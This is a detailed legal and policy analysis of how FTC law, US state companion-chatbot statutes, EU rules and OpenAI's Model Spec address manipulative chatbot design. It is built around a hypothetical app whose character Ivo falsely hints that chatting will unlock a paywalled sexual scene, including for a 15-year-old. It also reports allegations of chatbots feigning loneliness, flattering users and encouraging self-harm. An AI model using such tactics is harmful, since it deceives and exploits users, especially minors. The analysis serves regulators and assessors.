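None of these documents is a law. OpenAI's rules have the most direct effect, because the company trains and evaluates its models against them. But the rules are partly a target, because OpenAI usually writes them to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that its current models don't fully comply. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or miss unusual situations.

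The rules also differ in whether companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override them. The ban on proactive flirtation is at the highest level, so these companies aren't supposed to be able to switch it off. In the October 2025 version, the instruction never to quit a conversation about mental health is only a default that they can override. Someone assessing a companion app therefore can't assume that it follows the same rules as ChatGPT.

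A bigger limitation is that the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product. A chatbot could follow it fully inside an app with a tiny exit button, a streak that resets at midnight and hourly notifications. Joshi and colleagues give advice on these features, but companies don't have to adopt it.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims because it has published test scenarios that cover as many of its rules as possible with a few examples. Newer models comply with the rules more often. OpenAI believes that most of this improvement is real, but notes that a little of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few examples can reveal a rule that a model always ignores, but not one that it follows at first and breaks on the fifth request.

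Testers also need to record which version of the rules was in force, or they could count a response as a failure under a rule that was added later. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its preferred style of refusal to "safe completion", which is meant to be more helpful and open about limits. It added the section on flirtation and emotional closeness that October, principles for teenagers in December, and clearer limits on relationships with teenagers in August 2026.

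The rules for teenagers are strictest about relationships. According to a statement quoted by The Next Web, the model shouldn't even call itself a friend. OpenAI has begun publishing results from its teen safety tests, and the areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. Emotional dependence isn't among them, so outside testers should test for it, in conversations long enough for the chatbot to start acting like a friend.

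## How United States law tests for manipulative chatbot design

Congress has passed no law specifically about manipulative chatbots. Chatbot companies in the United States face a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, several new state laws on companion chatbots, and lawsuits from people who say an app injured them. The legal test differs among these, so a refusal that invites the user to try again can be lawful under one and unlawful under another.

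Suppose a companion app called Duskline has a character called Ivo. When a user asks for a sexual scene, Ivo replies, "I really shouldn't. But keep me company tonight and I might." After three such replies, the app shows a blurred picture and a button for a $15 monthly pass. Only the pass unlocks the scene, however long the user chats. Duskline admits anyone who types an adult's birth date. Its users include Dana, who is 34, and Leo, who is 15. Leo typed a false date but has since told Ivo that he is in tenth grade.

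### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and customers can't sue under it themselves. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead people. The claim can be implied, and the company doesn't have to intend the deception.
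2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a decision about the product, such as whether to buy it.

Ivo's hint meets the first condition because it falsely implies that keeping Ivo company might unlock the scene. On the second, Duskline would probably argue that no sensible adult believes what a flirtatious fictional character says. This is a good defence of "I'll love you forever" but a weak one for a statement about what the app will deliver. The third condition is easy to meet if Dana gives up after two hours and buys the pass. If she only wastes an evening, the FTC would have to argue that staying in the app is itself a decision about the product, which is plausible but less certain.

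Duskline could escape this test by making the hint true. If Ivo occasionally gave in after a long chat, the reply would no longer mislead anyone, but the variable reward would give users more reason to keep trying. A law against deception can therefore fail to cover the more effective version of the tactic.

### Unfairness under the FTC Act

A practice can be unfair without involving a false claim. Since 1994, the FTC Act has required the FTC to establish that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

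Dana's injury is $15 and some lost time. The FTC can treat a small loss as substantial if many customers suffer it, but it doesn't usually count emotional harm alone. It would be harder to show that Dana couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, because she saw the price and could have closed the app. Some adults also enjoy being teased, which counts as a benefit. A clearly priced pass for adults would probably survive this test even if Ivo were extremely annoying.

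The case is much stronger for Leo. Exposing a 15-year-old to sexual material is a more serious injury than a $15 charge, and his parents can't prevent it if they don't know about it. It is also hard to think of a benefit that would be lost by replacing the typed birth date with a proper age check, since adults who value the scenes could still get them.

The FTC has used the unfairness test against interfaces. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million to settle charges that a confusing button layout led players to make purchases they didn't want. Dana's purchase differs because she meant to make it. If Leo paid with a stored card and his parents never agreed, his purchase would look much more like the *Fortnite* ones.

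Duskline's pass is a subscription, so the federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act also applies. It requires clear terms, informed consent before the first charge and a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims about how it enrolled people in Prime and made cancelling difficult. If Ivo begged Dana to stay each time she tried to cancel, Duskline might face more legal risk under this law than from anything Ivo wrote about the locked scene.

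### What the FTC has done about chatbots

The FTC's staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022) sorts dark patterns into four groups: those that create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorised charges or undermine privacy choices. Ivo's false hint would fit in the first group. The report is guidance and adds no new legal test. It came out two months before ChatGPT, so it is about menus and checkout pages.

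In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they "monetize user engagement" and how they develop and approve characters. Truthful answers from Duskline to the same questions would show whether anyone had noticed that Ivo's refusals were leading users to buy passes. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, had pushed for the study and pointed to reports that employees may have warned their companies about risks to young users.

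The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. They don't appear to have led to a published report or a case so far. A newer investigation could lead to enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports by CBS and ABC that the FTC began looking in the summer of 2026 at whether AI companies had committed unfair or deceptive acts. The agency hasn't said which conduct it is examining, so the investigation may have nothing to do with companion chatbots.

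A complaint about Replika closely resembles Duskline's case. In January 2025, three organisations sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Replika's maker, Luka, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. They alleged faked testimonials and manipulative sales prompts that took advantage of users' vulnerability. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency doesn't have to act on it. Nearly two years later, there is no sign of a public case against Luka.

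The FTC also has a historical reason for caution. In 1978 it proposed limits on advertising sugary foods during children's television programmes. The Washington Post's editors wrote that this would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) retells this history to criticise the FTC's approach to AI. A case built on Leo's exposure to sexual content would be easier to defend against that criticism than one built on Dana's wasted evening.

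### California's definition of a dark pattern

California is one of the few places with a legal definition of "dark pattern". Since 2023, its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has defined one as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the regulations, the company's intent doesn't by itself determine whether an interface is a dark pattern. A company could estimate the effect with the same kind of A/B test it uses to measure engagement.

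The law uses this definition only for privacy, although the wording alone seems to cover Ivo. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. Companies also can't use dark patterns in the steps for exercising privacy rights, such as opting out of the sale of personal data. Dana's decision to buy a pass is neither privacy consent nor the exercise of a privacy right. If Ivo had written "Let Duskline share our chats and I'll show you", Duskline probably couldn't treat her yes as consent.

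### The first companion chatbot laws

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives operators these main duties:

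- If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial.
- The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis service, and must publish the details.
- Users must see a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- When the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.
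- For those minors, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

Starting in July 2027, operators must also send the state annual figures on crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

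None of these duties prevents Ivo from teasing Dana. Leo gets more protection, but only if Duskline "knows" his age. He told Ivo, but it isn't clear whether telling a chatbot counts as telling the company. Even if it does, the sexual content rule covers images and direct encouragement, so a written scene might not break it, although unlocking the blurred picture could.

An earlier draft of the California bill would have dealt with Ivo much more directly. It included a duty to take reasonable steps against "rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The draft protected adults as well as children. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, while the state's child psychiatrists supported it. Lawmakers replaced the reward limit with a duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial,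 a California Legislature digest shows. They also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew their support, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

Lawmakers had a reasonable case for narrowing the draft, because it also applied to "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which might have covered an ordinary offer of more help. But they could have deleted those words and kept the limit on unpredictable rewards, which would have applied if Ivo occasionally gave in.

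New York's statute, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. Rijo explains that it covers a companion only if the companion remembers earlier sessions to personalise engagement, raises emotional questions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users and must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces the law. Ivo would qualify if it remembers Dana and asks how she is feeling, but these duties don't restrict what it hints at.

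Disclosure is a weak remedy for this tactic. Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind CDT's catalogue of dark patterns, told Karpas for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Dana could read "Ivo is not human" every three hours and still want to know what is behind the blur.

Mills also lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the companion chatbot laws and says it focuses on protecting minors. An operator with users in Connecticut should compare its wording and dates with those of the other states' laws, because they differ more than their similar subject matter suggests.

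### Bans on manipulative engagement

Washington and Oregon went further in March 2026 with laws that restrict particular ways of keeping young users attached. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) treats these restrictions as rules for minors and warns that complying with California's law won't be enough to satisfy them.

The version of Washington's HB 2225 that the House passed differs slightly from the final law. In it, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. These are techniques that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship, and the bill gives eight examples:

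- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise that is meant to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults
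- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

The examples match much of the evidence on companions, including the pleading farewells. But they don't include the most effective farewell in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a hint at one more thing to say. The list is open-ended, so an enforcer could still argue that the hint prolongs an emotional relationship, though this would be harder to prove than when a character claims to feel abandoned.

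Oregon's SB 1546 covers more of the techniques that game designers use. According to a staff summary by the Oregon Legislature, it bans "rewards, emotional manipulation, or misrepresentation" that reinforce behaviour, prolong engagement or mislead users about what the companion is or can do. Oregon also has the broadest test of age. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the duties for minors apply if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, so a company may have to act on clues in the conversation.

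| Law | In force | When the rules for minors apply | Limits on manipulative engagement | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | No separate rules | None | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | The operator knows the user's age | None | Injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Emotional pressure, romance and some sales prompts | Attorney general and injured people |
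| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | The operator knows or has reason to believe | Rewards, emotional manipulation and misrepresentation | Injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Leo would have a good case in Oregon from January 2027. His remark about tenth grade gives Duskline reason to believe he is a minor. Ivo's hint offers a reward for staying, and because it is false, it also misrepresents what the companion can do.

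In Washington, Leo's strongest argument would concern suggestive content rather than manipulation. Operators must also take reasonable measures against "suggestive dialogue with minors", and Ivo's tease is suggestive whether or not it leads to a sale. The rule on purchases fits less well, because the pass unlocks a scene and doesn't keep the relationship going. It is again uncertain what Duskline knows about Leo's age. The law would cover an app "directed to minors" even if Duskline didn't know his age, but Gluck notes that the law doesn't define the phrase.

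Enforcement of these laws differs too. Miller Nash, another law firm, says that Oregon's attorney general has no role and that injured users have to bring their own cases. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general can enforce, but private plaintiffs have to show injury to their business or property. Leo could claim the $15 under that act, but a teenager who was upset and never paid probably couldn't sue.

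California may still follow, as a committee of the State Assembly approved SB 300 on 13 August 2026. According to Mills, the bill contains measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence. Dana's best argument in all of these places will be that Ivo lied, until a state adopts such a rule for adults.

### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress could override these laws, and several proposals would override at least some of them. A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In June, the White House offered to combine such a block with national online safety measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age checks (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A Senate draft from September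 would give AI companies a duty of care and also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these had become law by early December 2026. If one does, whether the companion laws survive will depend on its exceptions, especially those for child safety.

The FTC has also put pressure on state laws. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state legislation risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to alleged political bias. A policy statement can't repeal a state law, and this one seems a poor fit for the companion laws. A rule against feigned loneliness doesn't make any answer less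 accurate, and a company that openly states its limits would be hard to accuse of deception.

### How courts have treated design claims

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to a review of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The most important ruling so far came after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed.

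One of Garcia's arguments was that the app was a defective product. A plaintiff making this claim generally has to show that the thing is a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous and that the defect caused an injury. Character.AI replied that its app wasn't a product for this purpose. Conway held that it was, as far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools.

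Because of this distinction, Leo's lawyers in a case against Duskline would concentrate on the typed birth date, the lock and the timing of the sales screen, which are all features of the app. Ivo's words are harder to classify. "Keep me company tonight and I might" is a line of dialogue, but it also describes how the lock supposedly works. Leo's lawyers would still have to show that the design caused a serious injury, since product liability law generally doesn't compensate someone who has only lost money on a disappointing purchase.

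Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred the whole case. Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule that it wasn't speech, either. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision didn't bind other courts.

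The third common defence for internet companies is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. For example, it protects a forum when a user posts something defamatory. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a company would have to argue that the information really came from its users or training data. That argument seems weak, though it is a little stronger for a character that a user created. Section 230 wasn't among the main arguments in Conway's ruling, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the defence covers chatbots.

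An older case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), suggests that section 230 won't protect a reward system either. The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They said the app gave out trophies and streaks without explaining how to earn them, and that many users believed a speed above 100 miles per hour would bring a reward. A federal appeals court held that section 230 didn't bar the claim because the claim concerned Snap's own design. Duskline's lock is also its own design and also leaves users guessing what will earn the prize.

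Garcia's case ended before a trial could test these points. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as part of a wider settlement with numerous families, and the plaintiffs formally dropped the case on 15 October. A settlement establishes only that both sides preferred to end the case, so Mills is wrong to describe such settlements as "establishing concrete legal liability". The settlement does show that these claims can be expensive for a company even without a verdict.

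### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general have an easier task than Garcia had, because under consumer protection law they don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it promised safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. The states also treat ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence of manipulation.

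Each state filed separately in its own courts, although the states share lawyers and their complaints share long passages of text. Including Florida, which sued in June, judges in nine states will consider many of the same claims and could rule differently. Florida has asked for one of the strongest remedies, a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Private plaintiffs have filed about 16 more cases in California, where courts are handling many of them together.

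No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations. If the deception theory succeeds, Duskline's advertising could expose it to as much legal risk as Ivo does. A promise on the app store that Duskline is "for verified adults only" would be false for Leo from the moment he signed up, and the state could prove that without analysing any refusals.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three days before Garcia dropped her case. It still faces claims by states, including Kentucky, which alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, couldn't reproduce that behaviour, but the conversations dated from 2025 and the company had since added safety measures.

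The company is now selling its platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The sales still need court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026. Existing users' chats will go to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

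That exclusion addresses only part of the states' objection. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale and that, by their count, minors hold 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts. Deleting a teenager's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes two FTC orders that required companies to destroy such models or algorithms as well as the data. One concerned a weight-loss programme that had collected data from children under 13, and the other a photo app that had used people's biometric information.

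This could be the most costly remedy for Duskline. A fine or a $15 refund would let it keep a model that had learned how to keep teenagers trying from thousands of conversations like Leo's. Leo is too old for the federal rules on data from children under 13, so a regulator would need another ground, such as a false promise about how Duskline used his chats.

### Objections to these laws

Businesses complain that the new laws are vague. Before Oregon's governor signed SB 1546, Nalaschi, Stauss and Pinto (2026) warned that its undefined terms, combined with private lawsuits and fixed damages, could catch companies unintentionally. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about Washington's law, which might count a chatbot as a companion if it builds brand loyalty through a friendly personality.

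The size of the possible penalties makes this a serious objection. Suppose Ivo sends Leo 200 teasing messages. At $1,000 per violation, Duskline owes $200,000 if each message counts separately, but only $1,000 if they count as one violation. Some terms are clearer than others, though. A designer may struggle to tell when praise becomes "excessive", but can easily understand and test a rule against feigning abandonment when a child says goodbye. The best answer is probably more lists like Washington's, with clearer rules on counting violations.

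The free speech objection is stronger against some rules than others. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so protecting children doesn't justify every restriction. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. A rule that keeps minors away from sexual chatbot content is therefore fairly likely to survive a challenge. A rule that bars a chatbot character from saying it feels lonely is more likely to be struck down, because loneliness is a normal subject for fiction.

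Lawmakers can reduce that risk by regulating what the company does with the dialogue. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so Duskline has no right to falsely hint at what its customers will get. Rules on random rewards, sales screens and age checks also interfere less with expression than limits on the feelings a character can express. On this view, the part California dropped from its draft would have been among the easier parts to defend.

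Adults' freedom to choose is a good argument against banning Duskline's pass outright, and Washington and Oregon largely accept it by banning manipulative engagement only for minors. The argument is weaker for tactics that people don't notice. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may need to decide which of these are acceptable, because users can't avoid tactics they haven't noticed. A modest rule for adults would let Dana buy any scene she likes at a clear price, and require Ivo to tell her the first time she asks that chatting won't unlock it.

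## How European, British and Chinese rules test for it

No European Union law in force deals specifically with AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, list the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law as laws that may apply. Their list omits consumer law, which may also apply and is the most likely of the four to cover a gamified refusal.

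Suppose Duskline opens in France, where Dana and Leo now live, and changes only the price of the pass, to €15. An assessor could start with the AI Act's ban, then ask what kind of service Duskline is, and finally turn to consumer and data law, which cover nearly every business. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a refusal like Ivo's, so everything below about how a law would treat Duskline is legal inference.

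### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to AI systems sold or used in the EU, whatever the size of the company. Under paragraph 1(a), an assessor has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
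3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

Paragraph 1(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whether or not they use a manipulative technique. The assessor still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm.

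An effect is enough under the second condition, even though "purposefully" suggests a test of intent, and under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended the harm. In guidelines on Article 5 published in February 2025, the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. The guidelines don't bind courts.

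Harm is the difficult condition to meet. Under the guidelines, it includes psychological and financial harm, and whether it is enough depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can add up, but Dana's loss of one evening and €15 is very unlikely to be enough. Being lonely wouldn't help her case under paragraph 1(b), because the guidelines exclude loneliness as something anyone may experience. They leave open the possibility that exploiting it could fall under 1(a).

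Leo's age counts as a vulnerability. The guidelines give the example of a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively, and Ivo would be similar if he occasionally gave in. Making the hint true might help Duskline defeat an American deception claim, but it would strengthen the European one. The assessor would still need evidence of harm, such as logs of Leo chatting through the night or a clinician's account of how the sexual material affected him. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

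### Whether the Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which seems written for dark patterns, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An assessor doesn't have to prove intent or any further harm.

Article 25 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public at their request. A private conversation with a model does neither. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) described such chatbots as being in a "regulatory grey zone". Article 25 also exempts small companies and doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Ivo is Duskline's own character and talks to one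 person at a time, so Article 25 probably doesn't apply to him. Character.AI's position is less clear because its users publish characters for one another.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT qualified because it automatically determines when to search the web. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" and that OpenAI did not contest this description.

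The label matters because Article 25 covers platforms and not search engines. The designation therefore doesn't seem to bring ChatGPT's wording or buttons under the dark pattern rule. It does require OpenAI, by January 2027, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to internal data. Data access could matter a great deal for gamified refusals, since only the provider can currently measure the retry rate. OpenAI may argue that researchers are entitled to data about search and not about refusals, and nobody has tested that yet.

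The duty to reduce systemic risks can cover engagement design. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that in February 2026 it had preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, in breach of the DSA. TikTok can still contest the finding, but the case is a better guide to how the Commission might treat streaks and notifications than anything it has done about chatbots.

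Regulators can reach Grok more easily than most chatbots because it is built into X, a platform. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* drew this contrast with ChatGPT. After the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, the Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. The proceedings concern the images, not Ani's levels. A month earlier, the Commission had fined X €120 million, partly under Article 25, because anyone could pay for a blue tick that suggested X had verified them. That decision shows that a misleading symbol is enough for a breach, at least on a platform.

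The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) asked the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots and to add them as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027.

### Consumer law and the average consumer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005 and covers any business dealing with consumers, so it applies to Duskline regardless of its size or whether it is a platform. A practice is unfair if it misleads people, pressures them aggressively or falls short of professional diligence. It must also be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not have taken otherwise. Intent is irrelevant, and nobody has to show that a customer lost money.

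The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, a standard that protects a good deal of fiction. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, recorded an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI insisting in November 2026, "I am quite human, I assure you". Few adults would believe this from an Oscar Wilde character, though the claim may still breach the AI Act's separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. As under American law, Ivo's hint is harder to excuse as fiction, because even a cautious adult can check it only by trying.

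If Duskline targets a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, or could foresee that its practice would affect that group in particular, the assessor judges the practice from the perspective of the group's average member. The EU's top court also accepted in 2024 that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, which weakens the argument that a sensible person would have seen through the tease.

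European law also makes it easier than American law does to complain about wasted time. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, so Dana has a complaint as soon as the false hint keeps her in the chat, even before she buys anything. Courts don't have to follow the guidance, but under it she doesn't need the step that was weakest in her American case against Duskline.

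An A/B test would be good evidence. If 4 percent of users buy the pass after a plain refusal and 9 percent buy it after Ivo's, then about five in nine of the purchases after Ivo's refusal would not have happened without the tease. The directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one, so a court could reach the same conclusion without such figures, or a different one despite them.

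The directive lists practices that are always unfair, and one is directly urging children to buy something. If Ivo writes "Get the pass, tenth-grader" to Leo, the assessor doesn't need to show any effect on Leo's decision. "Keep me company tonight and I might" is not direct enough for the list, so the assessor would have to apply the ordinary test.

### Data protection law and the Replika fine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a gamified refusal only where personal data is involved. It requires companies to process that data fairly and on a valid legal basis, and to build data protection into the design. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines that sort deceptive design patterns into six groups. One is "stirring", which means steering people's choices about their data through emotion or visual nudges.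 The guidelines are about social media, but the duty of fairness they are based on also covers chatbots.

If Ivo writes "Tell me your wildest secret and I'll think about it", he is using the locked scene to extract information. Data protection law gives special protection to what Dana reveals about her sex life, and Duskline would probably need her explicit consent to use it. Consent she gave to win a game might not be valid. If Ivo only takes up her time, data protection law adds little protection.

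A company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, and a regulator can act without showing that anyone was harmed.

Italy's regulator used this law in April 2025 to fine Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no working age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. Mills treats age verification as the most urgent compliance test for companion apps, and the fine supports that. The decision wasn't about what Replika's characters wrote to keep people talking, so it doesn't show that pleading or teasing breaches the GDPR. Duskline would therefore face much more legal risk for relying on a typed birth date than for Ivo's dialogue.

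### What the KIDS Act would add

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a law that does address the dialogue, the KIDS Act, which would protect children across social media, games, app stores and chatbots. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

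Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out the other duties in Article 14:

- By default, a chatbot may not reuse what a minor wrote in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although the smallest companies are exempt from the monitoring.
- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game may not switch itself on or take a prominent place, and minors must be able to opt out easily.

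The duties are the same for companions and general chatbots, so the separate categories make little difference. ChatGPT and Claude would be covered along with Replika. The lawyer Peter Caddock points out in Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) that the rules would also cover many services whose providers don't think of them as being for children. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the obligations apply unless the provider has used an age check to establish that a user is over 18. A typed birth date would hardly count as such a check, so Duskline would owe these duties to Leo and might have to treat Dana as a possible child until it checked her age.

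The main criticism is that nobody knows how to test for dependency before it appears. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but months of them might leave the child relying on the chatbot instead of on people. A company can't test months of such messages on children before release. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The smallest companies are exempt from monitoring, although their chatbots could cause dependency just as easily.

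This objection is right about dependency, but it weakens the rule less than it seems to, because the duty concerns designs that are *likely* to create dependency, and a tester can look for those in an afternoon. Roeingh's examples of the grey area include a bot that acts upset when the child leaves and one that presents itself as irreplaceable. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells shows that researchers can count such replies. Regulators could name these replies in a list like Washington's and leave the harder question of attachment to monitoring after release.

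Limiting a chatbot's memory makes a relationship with it feel less continuous, but a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss a danger, so the proposal has a safety exception. That exception would plausibly also cover a record that the chatbot has already refused a request. Without that record, Leo could repeat a refused request every evening as if it were new.

Article 9 of the proposal also targets compulsive use, including notifications that pull minors back and schemes in which they lose benefits unless they return regularly. This describes a streak, but the provision is about social media and video platforms, which leaves a gap for chatbots. Galissaire (2026) writes in a later article, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, that the chatbot duties also include measures on potentially addictive design. A streak in a companion app might therefore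 be covered, though less certainly than the same streak on TikTok.

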